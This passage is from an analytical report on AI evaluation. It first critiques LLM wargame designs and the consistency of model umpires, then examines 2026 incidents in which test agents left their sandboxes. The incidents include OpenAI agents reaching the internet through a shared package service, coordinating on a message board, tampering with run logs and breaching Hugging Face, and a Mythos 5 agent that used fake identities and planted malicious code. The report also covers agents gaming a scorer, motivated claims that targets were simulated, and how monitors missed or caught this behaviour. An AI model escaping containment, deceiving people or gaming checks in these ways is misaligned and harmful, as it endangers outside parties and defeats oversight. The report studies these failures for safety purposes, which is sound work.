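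The rules of the game may be a simpler explanation. The side whose action had the higher value gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. One of the eight concessions was to cease military activity and propose a ceasefire, but the other side couldn't end the game by agreeing. A game ended only through conquest, surrender, mutual destruction or the time limit, so conceding nearly always meant losing territory and getting nothing in return. The scenarios also discouraged concessions. Players read in one that backing down would cause allies to defect, and in another that success "requires decisive nuclear action". The models may well be reluctant to concede, but the experiment would be more convincing if a concession could sometimes have helped.

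Payne's scale also causes trouble when it comes to counting nuclear attacks, because it gives some threats a higher value than actual strikes.

| Action | Value | Does a nuclear weapon hit a target? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Threat | 350 | No |
| Limited Nuclear Use | 450 | Yes |
| Expanded Nuclear Campaign | 725 | Yes |
| Strategic Nuclear Threat | 850 | No |
| Final Nuclear Warning | 950 | No |
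| Strategic Nuclear War | 1,000 | Yes |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games and defines it as any action with a value of 450 or more. On that definition, a threat to destroy cities counts as use even if nobody fires a weapon. In one game, Claude wrote that it was choosing this threat to pressure the opponent "while staying below actual nuclear use". Claude had no information showing that the threat ranked above a strike on the scale. Nuclear weapons were clearly common in these games, but the 95% may overstate how often anyone used them.

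The game could also alter a move after the player had chosen it. To simulate accidents, it gave each action at the nuclear level a 5 to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more extreme. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times through such an accident, after choosing a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once. In some footnotes, Payne confuses the result with the player's decision and writes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war.

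The clearest difference was between games with and without a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. The median of its highest value in each game rose from 175 to 900. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. But the fixed ending in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* had a similar effect, which makes it more likely that deadlines encourage escalation.

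### Free text and a model as umpire

Hogan and Brennen removed the menu. In their system, Snow Globe, each player describes its plans in ordinary prose, and any action possible in real life is allowed. A language model acts as the umpire and has to "weave" the plans into an account of what happens next. The instruction "Include unexpected consequences" was enough to make the umpire add events that no player had planned, such as riots. People can take over any role, including the umpire's.

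To test the system, Hogan and Brennen used a dispute between two fictional countries over a province. Each leader was either a "dove", which had to avoid war at all costs, or a "hawk", which put national interests first even if that meant war. They ran each combination 20 times. Two doves ended up in armed conflict once, a dove and a hawk 4 times, and two hawks 14 times.

Hogan and Brennen contrast this result with the finding in *Human vs. Machine* that models couldn't account for the players' backgrounds. The two results are compatible, though. A model could easily follow a direct instruction for a leader to avoid war at all costs but make little use of a description of someone's background, from which it has to infer how that person would behave.

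The umpire may also have contributed to the wars. Hogan and Brennen say that when it performed badly, it often repeated itself or invented plans the players had never made. If it associates hawks with war, it can write one into the story even when neither side ordered it. The rate of 14 in 20 therefore reflects the behavior of both the players and the umpire. In a game with a fixed menu, a researcher can at least check which action the player selected.

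### How often an umpire changes its mind

Epstein measured the inconsistency that free judgement introduces. He took 378 actions from nine games of a scripted exercise and kept every die roll the same, so only a different ruling could change an outcome. An AI judge ruled on all the actions and later ruled on them all again. In one condition, called semi-rigid adjudication, it started from the difficulty given by the exercise's formula and could adjust the result within limits. In the other, it set the difficulty freely.

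| Judge | Outcomes that changed, semi-rigid | Outcomes that changed, free |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

A judge with a rule to start from was much more consistent. Keeping the formula's number doesn't fully explain this, because Opus was more consistent than Gemini even though it kept the number in only 16.4% of its semi-rigid rulings, compared with Gemini's 92.9%. Switching judges changed only about 3 percentage points more outcomes than running the same judge twice, and nine games are too few to be sure of that difference. For these two models, the amount of freedom the judge had mattered more than which model was judging.

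A panel of four models changed 40 of the formula's outcomes, but this hardly shows in the overall success rate. Some actions went from failure to success and others from success to failure, so the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. Disagreement within the panel didn't help to identify the doubtful cases either, because its rulings changed the formula's outcome about equally often whether its members were close together or far apart. Members could say they were not sure, but none did in 1,511 rulings.

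Whether this matters depends on how many rulings support a conclusion. One of the exercise's four published findings was about a new generation of AI agents continuing the previous one's work. It rested on 15 rulings, and the number of games in which it appeared changed every time Epstein reran a judge, ranging from six to nine of the nine games. Another finding, about a condition for releasing future agents, rested on 190 rulings and appeared in all nine games in every run but one.

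None of this shows which rulings were right, as Epstein stresses. A table that rejects the mill dam every time is consistent, but it is wrong if the flood would have destroyed the bridge. Judging real inventions is probably also harder than the test suggests, because every action in the test came with stated odds and a list of arguments. An agent that does something unexpected mid-task doesn't usually supply these.

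A fixed menu is better for comparing many models on the same decision, provided researchers don't treat the results as rates of real-world behaviour. To find out what a model might think of by itself, they need free moves and therefore an umpire. A semi-rigid umpire seems a good compromise for moves that resemble something in the rules. For other moves, there may be no sensible number to start from, and the ruling again depends on judgement.

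Wargamers' advice for that situation includes recording the reason for each ruling. Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming researcher whom Epstein cites, argues that the umpire is the dominant player because the umpire decides what happens to everyone else's moves. He recommends analysing the umpire's decisions in the same way as the players'. In Millennium Challenge, the control group's rulings mattered more than anything either commander did after 29 July. Much of what the public knows about those rulings comes from Van Riper's report, which the Pentagon didn't release until 2024, eleven years after a researcher at the National Security Archive requested it.

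## The OpenAI test runs that led to the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's hacking tests in July 2026 had a sandbox and an automatic scorer but, unlike a wargame, no umpire. No monitor was reading the agents' reasoning as they worked. Agents got out of the sandbox and onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The scorer would have given an agent that joined the break-in the same mark as one that solved its task honestly, as long as both submitted the right flag.

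### The test and its boundary

OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do on the ExploitGym test, so it ran the test without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its products. Agents were instructed to capture each flag using only the specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. Many of the tasks were probably impossible to complete using only the specified vulnerability.

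The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and many ran for several days. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

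The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI meant each one to work alone. They needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a package service it ran on its own network. All the agents shared Artifactory, which had an internet connection for fetching packages.

### Warnings in May and June

OpenAI's August technical report traces the behaviour to training runs in the spring. On 12 May, an agent needed a file it couldn't get, guessed that another agent might have it, and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Other agents began finding such notes and leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. On the same day, agents in a separate research project used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no connection between that episode and the July break-in, but the main elements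 of the July attack had all appeared six weeks earlier.

People at OpenAI noticed some of this. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to Artifactory, and the next day a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the alert to the run and found that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic took Artifactory offline on 4 July.

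The outage led to a more thorough response. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, closed the route the agents had used to become administrators, and rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the message board. OpenAI resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders responsible for this response didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although responders had identified it on 27 June.

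OpenAI seems to have treated the outage as a security fault in one service. That would explain why it repaired the fault and then gave agents the same kind of tasks again, with the same reasons to look for a way out. The first agent regained internet access just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July.

### From the restart to disclosure

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests |
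| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and set up a new message board |
| 9 July | Agents take over an application that a customer runs on Modal, a cloud computing company, and use it as an outside base |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posts them to the board |
| 11 July | Agents extract secrets from a Hugging Face server, then run their own commands on it |
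| 12 July | Agents gain administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face machines |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters; a security alert leads OpenAI to start shutting ExploitGym down |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
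| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly |

By OpenAI's count, the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says its own customers' data and products were unaffected.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe, and OpenAI's ExploitGym runs continued for another two days. The attack had also weakened partly by accident, because a large share of the agents on the board, including all the main coordinators that METR identified, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an outside process killed them.

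### About 1,200 agents on one board

METR found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched apparently never used it. About 700 of those that did took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% participated, though some may have done so only briefly.

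The agents divided up the work. One agent with a large budget took over the notes of another that was running out of time. While it was active, the agent with the large budget sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own runs, because the results might help the other agents. METR believes the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even with a very long run.

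Misunderstood rules don't explain this attack, though they might explain some of the cheating that AISI found in its own tests. Many agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One acknowledged this and went on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part, and one vetoed another's plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this social engineering. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried.

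The board also undermined the test because an evaluation like ExploitGym treats each run as a measurement of one agent, but some agents on the board helped each other find the intended solutions. A run with such help could earn its flag through the intended vulnerability and still overstate what the agent can do alone. Neither the flag nor a check of which vulnerability the agent used would show that it had help.

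### A check that did not exist

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks without attacking the target. As METR understands it, they could have submitted these flags and received perfect scores. OpenAI confirms that its scorer didn't check how an agent obtained its flag.

The agents believed that the evaluation checked whether they had used the supplied vulnerability. The ExploitGym paper, which they had read, describes such a check, and their instructions gave the same impression. Their conclusion was reasonable, but OpenAI hadn't implemented the check. Many of the agents already had a flag that would have passed, yet they spent days looking for ways to satisfy the missing check. Some agents also tampered with the records of their own runs. METR found successful but small-scale tampering in about 7% of the transcripts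 and couldn't rule out more. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see.

This search led agents to attack Hugging Face for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI, many continued the attack because of what they believed about the scorer, even though they had found the correct flag days earlier.

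If the agents had known that a flag alone was enough, many would probably have submitted one and stopped. The scores would have been worthless, but the Hugging Face intrusion might not have happened. There is still good reason to check how an agent got its flag, because a real check would at least have denied points for flags the agents had worked out. But the case suggests that a strict rule can be dangerous when the task is impossible and the agent has no acceptable way to finish. OpenAI now says that agents should ask for clarification or stop safely in such cases, and it is expanding its use of training graders that reward this.

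OpenAI says the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score". That is true of the extra work, since the flags they already had would have passed. But it's unclear how many agents eventually submitted such a flag and got credit for it. METR didn't look closely at the final submissions, and many runs ended abruptly.

The missing check also affects how to read OpenAI's results on this benchmark. The same model can score much higher without the check, so readers can compare OpenAI's results fairly with the published ones only if they know which rule OpenAI applied.

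### Solutions or the scorer?

OpenAI and METR describe the agents' motive differently. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that the models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. In its August technical report, OpenAI similarly said that the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, and that stealing answers was secondary.

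METR based this partly on 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An AI model read their transcripts and recorded every motive it found, then picked the main one.

| Motive | Agents that expressed it | Agents for which it was the main motive |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 | About 60 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 | About 30 |

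Nearly all the agents expressed both motives, so the disagreement is mostly about which came first. METR didn't have time to check the classifications carefully, and says the two motives were often hard to separate. A transcript of another agent's run could both contain a solution and show what the scorer accepted.

METR's account seems more convincing for agents that already had a correct flag and believed their task was impossible. They would have expected no legitimate solution to exist, so they had little reason to steal one. But solutions clearly mattered too, because the search for Hugging Face credentials began when an agent found a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at CyberGym, a similar benchmark, and agents later downloaded a large private CyberGym file. OpenAI's summary, published the same day as METR's report, is closer to METR's view than OpenAI's technical report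 is, because the summary describes how beliefs about the scorer led the agents to continue.

Storing the answers where an agent can't reach them would remove one reason for it to break out of a test, but it might still break out to learn how its work will be graded.

### What METR could and could not examine

Two METR staff members and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. During the first two visits, they had roughly 285 transcripts, which OpenAI estimated covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts, which METR believes cover a little over 90% of what the agents did on the main board.

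OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. The investigation did not cover the training runs in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, or the quality of OpenAI's internal investigation. METR couldn't run the experimental model or retrieve data directly from OpenAI's systems, but it could ask for more data, which OpenAI provided several times.

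There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search and summarise it. METR found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, so the report may be too charitable to those agents. METR didn't catch the model lying but can't rule that out. The basic counts are probably reliable because the researchers could check them against the board, but the findings about motives and deception depend more on the model's judgement.

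OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning and removed some figures and details about how it had trained the experimental model. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR accepted no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

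METR also knew that its report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. It says this influenced some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI evidently didn't use its powers to remove every unwelcome finding, since the report contradicts OpenAI's account of the motive and reveals that the scorer lacked a check. The concern is more that the report's emphasis and tone were affected, which a statement about redactions can't rule out.

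### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the sandboxes off from Artifactory, which it later removed from that environment. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the experimental model. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published its findings on 26 August.

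The new containment rules are based on the assumption that any single part of the system can fail. According to OpenAI, high-risk tests must run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. The tests can't connect to the internet directly or through another service, except for a tightly controlled one that provides cached pages for particular needs. This addresses the main weakness of the old boundary, which blocked the agents' own connections but let them use a shared service that was connected to the internet.

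OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it wasn't using them on these tests. It now requires them for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved how well its monitors recognise this kind of behaviour after seeing what happened.

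An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, the alert worked and responders correctly identified the source, but they let the run continue. OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts may therefore matter more than the extra monitoring. It expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the case concerns a problem faced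 by "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

OpenAI's own chronology supports part of the state's argument. By the end of June, its staff had seen agents get past the sandbox's restrictions and had found the message board. It is less clear whether they should also have expected hundreds of agents to cooperate in an attack on another company, since OpenAI knows of no earlier case of a group of agents doing so.

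## Test agents that acted on the live internet at AISI and Anthropic

The agents that broke into Hugging Face first had to escape a sandbox. At AISI, also in July 2026, test agents reached real people and organisations without having to escape, because AISI had given them internet access, expecting them only to download tools. In a separate set of hacking tests on Anthropic's models, the agents had internet access by mistake, although they were told in their instructions that they had none.

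### What happened in AISI's test

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that compared a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI tested seven models on the two ranges in a total of 122 runs. Each agent worked in a virtual machine, isolated from AISI's other systems, and had to solve a hacking challenge. AISI wanted to know what the models could do for a capable attacker, so it gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

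In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the number of runs better indicates how common the behaviour was. Even the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and used this material. According to Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, this material is probably what GPT-5.6 Sol discovered.

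Mythos 5 mainly attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people will install. It proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, researched the project's maintainers, and created several fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. It also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions for AI coding tools to pick up.

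None of this worked. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being careful.

AISI found out on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. But the behaviour had started on 25 July, and AISI was not monitoring the agents' actions as they worked. An agent that used only its ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports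 that AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

### AISI's list of causes

AISI lists the agents' persistence and the difficulty of the challenge among the causes, and accepts that its own design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree". In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without leaving the intended scope. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because in some other runs an agent had the instructions it needed for the intended solution and still acted this way.

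The list also includes the open internet and the lack of live monitoring. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

AISI had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. Alignment training is meant to make models respect such limits unprompted, and it had previously been unclear whether models with that training still needed to be told. A human security tester would know without being told that a stranger's software project is not part of the exercise, so the missing rule hardly excuses the agent. It is still a gap in the test, because these runs can't show whether Mythos 5 would have obeyed such a rule.

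### Replaying the attack with different information

AISI addressed that question in October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replayed the most serious run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so an agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers edited that summary and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI model simulated the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet.

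The original summary called real people and systems "persona" and "sim", which could have misled the model when it resumed work. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced these with neutral words. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the agent was on the real internet. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

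After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Three of the 25 runs ignored a direct prohibition, which is worrying, but the other 22 obeyed it. The prohibition stopped most of the attacks after sixteen facts about the target had made no visible difference, which suggests that the rule missing from AISI's list mattered a good deal. With only 25 runs, the true rate of disobedience could be from about 3% to 31%.

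The replays test whether a model will stop an attack that is already under way, which may be harder than not starting one. The researchers also counted a run as continuing if the model only prepared for a further attack. Across ten models with 225 replays each, 42% of runs continued. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued, but most of the other models often did in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm a real person. This gap between the models' answers and their actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

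### Comparison with newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues also wrote 100 simulated scenarios to test whether the behaviour was limited to one run. Each scenario gave the agent a hacking challenge with a stated target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and what reason it gave when it didn't.

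| Model | Runs that tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
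| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail. A more capable model that reasoned the same way might well carry out the attack. The rate for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, since 153 of its 200 runs reached the model's context limit before their planned end.

Anthropic's newer models clearly attacked less than Mythos 5, but they were also better at recognising the test. Mythos 5 suggested that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer models suggested this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just recognise when they are being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this.

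Anthropic's own simulations are also less reassuring about the newer models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in a hacking task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved this way about 30% of the time, compared with 1% or less in AISI's scenarios. The two tests measured different things, and much of the gap may be because Anthropic's task could not be solved within its scope. Neither figure is a rate to expect in real use.

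### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

The September assessment mainly covered four of Anthropic's own incidents. All four happened in hacking tests that one outside partner had built, where a configuration error gave the agents internet access. The prompts didn't specify which systems were in scope.

| Model | What it did | How it interpreted the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and used credentials from one of 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database | Said repeatedly that it was in a simulation |
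| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Decided it was on a copy of the whole internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet examined in depth |

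OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its transcripts. Anthropic found the first three incidents this way and reported them on 30 July. It missed the Opus 4.6 incident from January because it had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August while collecting material for METR. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work and found no other cases as serious.

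Other companies have had similar problems. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an August disclosure by Meta about an outside cyber evaluation of its Muse Spark 1.1 model and a September report that a Google model had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems.

AISI deliberately opened the internet in its test and could have reconsidered that decision, but nobody at Anthropic seems to have known that there was anything to reconsider in its own test. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When that failed, there were no explicit limits in the prompt and no live monitor to stop the agent.

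### Did the agents think it was all part of the test?

Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated in both AISI's test and Anthropic's. If it sincerely believed this, it acted on a factual mistake, and deceiving a simulated employee can be legitimate in a hacking exercise. Anthropic's October assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), doesn't seem to accept this as an excuse. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

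The defence fits the internal research model best, because it tested whether the internet was real and stopped once it realised it was. But in most of Anthropic's replays the same model carried on attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company but was mistaken about whether it had permission. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

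The evidence is less favourable to Mythos 5. Anthropic replayed the PyPI incident and found that making the environment look more real barely changed what the model did, although it became more likely to acknowledge possible harm. It stopped only when the evidence that the environment was real was unambiguous. In several places, the model reasoned that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, which is not how an agent would reason if it cared about the difference.

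Its arguments were also poor. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human developers keep such files. In 12% of answers, the model treated the 2026 date as a sign of a simulation. It also argued that a fair exercise must have a solution, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution.

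Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, partly because every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that let the agent continue. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the maintainer was a real person, so good arguments were available for the right conclusion and bad ones were less necessary. A fairer comparison would include simulated targets.

Anthropic partly avoided this problem in an experiment that showed each tool output from the PyPI incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the run. These copies were much more likely to see signs of a real system than the agent had been during the incident. The model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly when it had no task to finish. Similarly, in AISI's replays, the longer Mythos 5 worked on the task, the more often it said the maintainer was simulated.

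This doesn't prove that Mythos 5 knew the truth. A direct question about harm prompts a model to consider harm, which models in AISI's replays often didn't do unprompted. Depending on the model, they mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked. Carelessness may explain some of the gap between what the models said and did. Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity and found only weak evidence that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

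A model's claim that it is in a simulation is therefore poor evidence of what it believes, and even poorer evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. On 30 July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims based on what the model said. Models also claim to be in a simulation during real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic contained such claims.

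Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that nothing is real. This is sensible for Mythos 5, which wrote that people were not real when they were. It is harder to apply to GPT-6 Astra, which correctly wrote in 89% of AISI's simulated runs that its tool results were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the limits of its task, but they are weaker evidence that it would attack a real developer.

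### Unintended actions during ordinary tasks

Hacking tests invite agents to think like attackers, which might suggest that the problem is confined to them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites and systems:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
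- submitting a sensitive form that the model should not have submitted
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the model's own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It says the cases had minimal effects and were much less severe than the earlier hacking incidents.

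The cases Anthropic describes in detail came from tasks such as searching the web, filling in forms, collecting data and scientific analysis, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on PyTorchKR, a Korean developers' forum. Anthropic attributes most of them to persistence, meaning that the model worked around obstacles instead of stopping when it couldn't finish a task as given.

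These agents did far less harm than those in the hacking tests, but they had no fictional attack to join. A model that uses a link shortener to get past a limit on its tool treats the limit as an obstacle rather than an instruction. The designers may have meant the limit to be both a technical barrier and an instruction, but the tool enforced only what they had programmed.

### How much realism to give up

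AISI and Anthropic have both restricted internet access since these incidents. AISI no longer gives agents open access as standard in its cyber tests, and staff must justify it each time. It is also adding detailed network controls to its ranges, monitors that can block an action during a run, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Under Anthropic's guidance of 31 August, cyber evaluations by default have no internet access and connect only to the model itself. In October, Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed its security and monitoring measures.

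A model tested in a sealed network may seem less capable than it would be in the hands of real attackers, who look things up and download tools. For a capability test, that underestimate seems acceptable and often avoidable, because evaluators can put the expected tools inside the sandbox. Skill at deceiving unsuspecting developers is also a capability, but evaluators should not measure it by having an agent try to deceive real developers.

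Allowing only a few useful websites, an obvious compromise, would not have prevented either of the worst incidents if the list had included GitHub and PyPI. Both are normal places to get software, but the agents misused them by creating accounts and posting material. The controls would have to allow downloads and block everything else, but OpenAI's agents got out through a service meant only for fetching packages.

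A simulated internet avoids harm to outsiders, but it measures propensity less well if the model notices the simulation, and GPT-6 Astra noticed nearly every time. Heavier use of simulation could also make the agents' excuse more reasonable, because an agent that assumes the internet is fake will usually be right if most tests simulate it. Evaluators would then find it harder to distinguish a reckless agent from one that has recognised a simulation.

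Better instructions are the easiest safeguard to add. Anthropic now asks evaluators to state which targets, actions and networks are in scope, and to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). In Anthropic's incidents, the prompt falsely claimed that the agent had no internet access. An agent that believed this claim had some reason to conclude that any internet it could reach must be simulated. An instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network. AISI's replays suggest that a clear prohibition would prevent most such attacks but not all. Evaluators who want to know how agents handle vague requests will still need some tests without a prohibition, and those tests need the strongest containment.

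Live monitoring would preserve the most realism, since the agent could use the real internet until it did something wrong. Anthropic still permits internet access in some tests of unreleased models, if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its declared scope. When Anthropic tried its monitors on the earlier incidents, the live ones that block actions caught the behaviour reliably, but a new set that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

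## Why agents leave the intended route

OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic all name persistence as a cause of their incidents. This explains little, because an agent that leaves the intended route has by definition kept going where another would have stopped. Researchers have also studied more specific causes: tasks with no solution, long reasoning, training that rewarded shortcuts, the wording of instructions, and the example of other agents. They have tested some of these in controlled experiments, but have only correlations for others.

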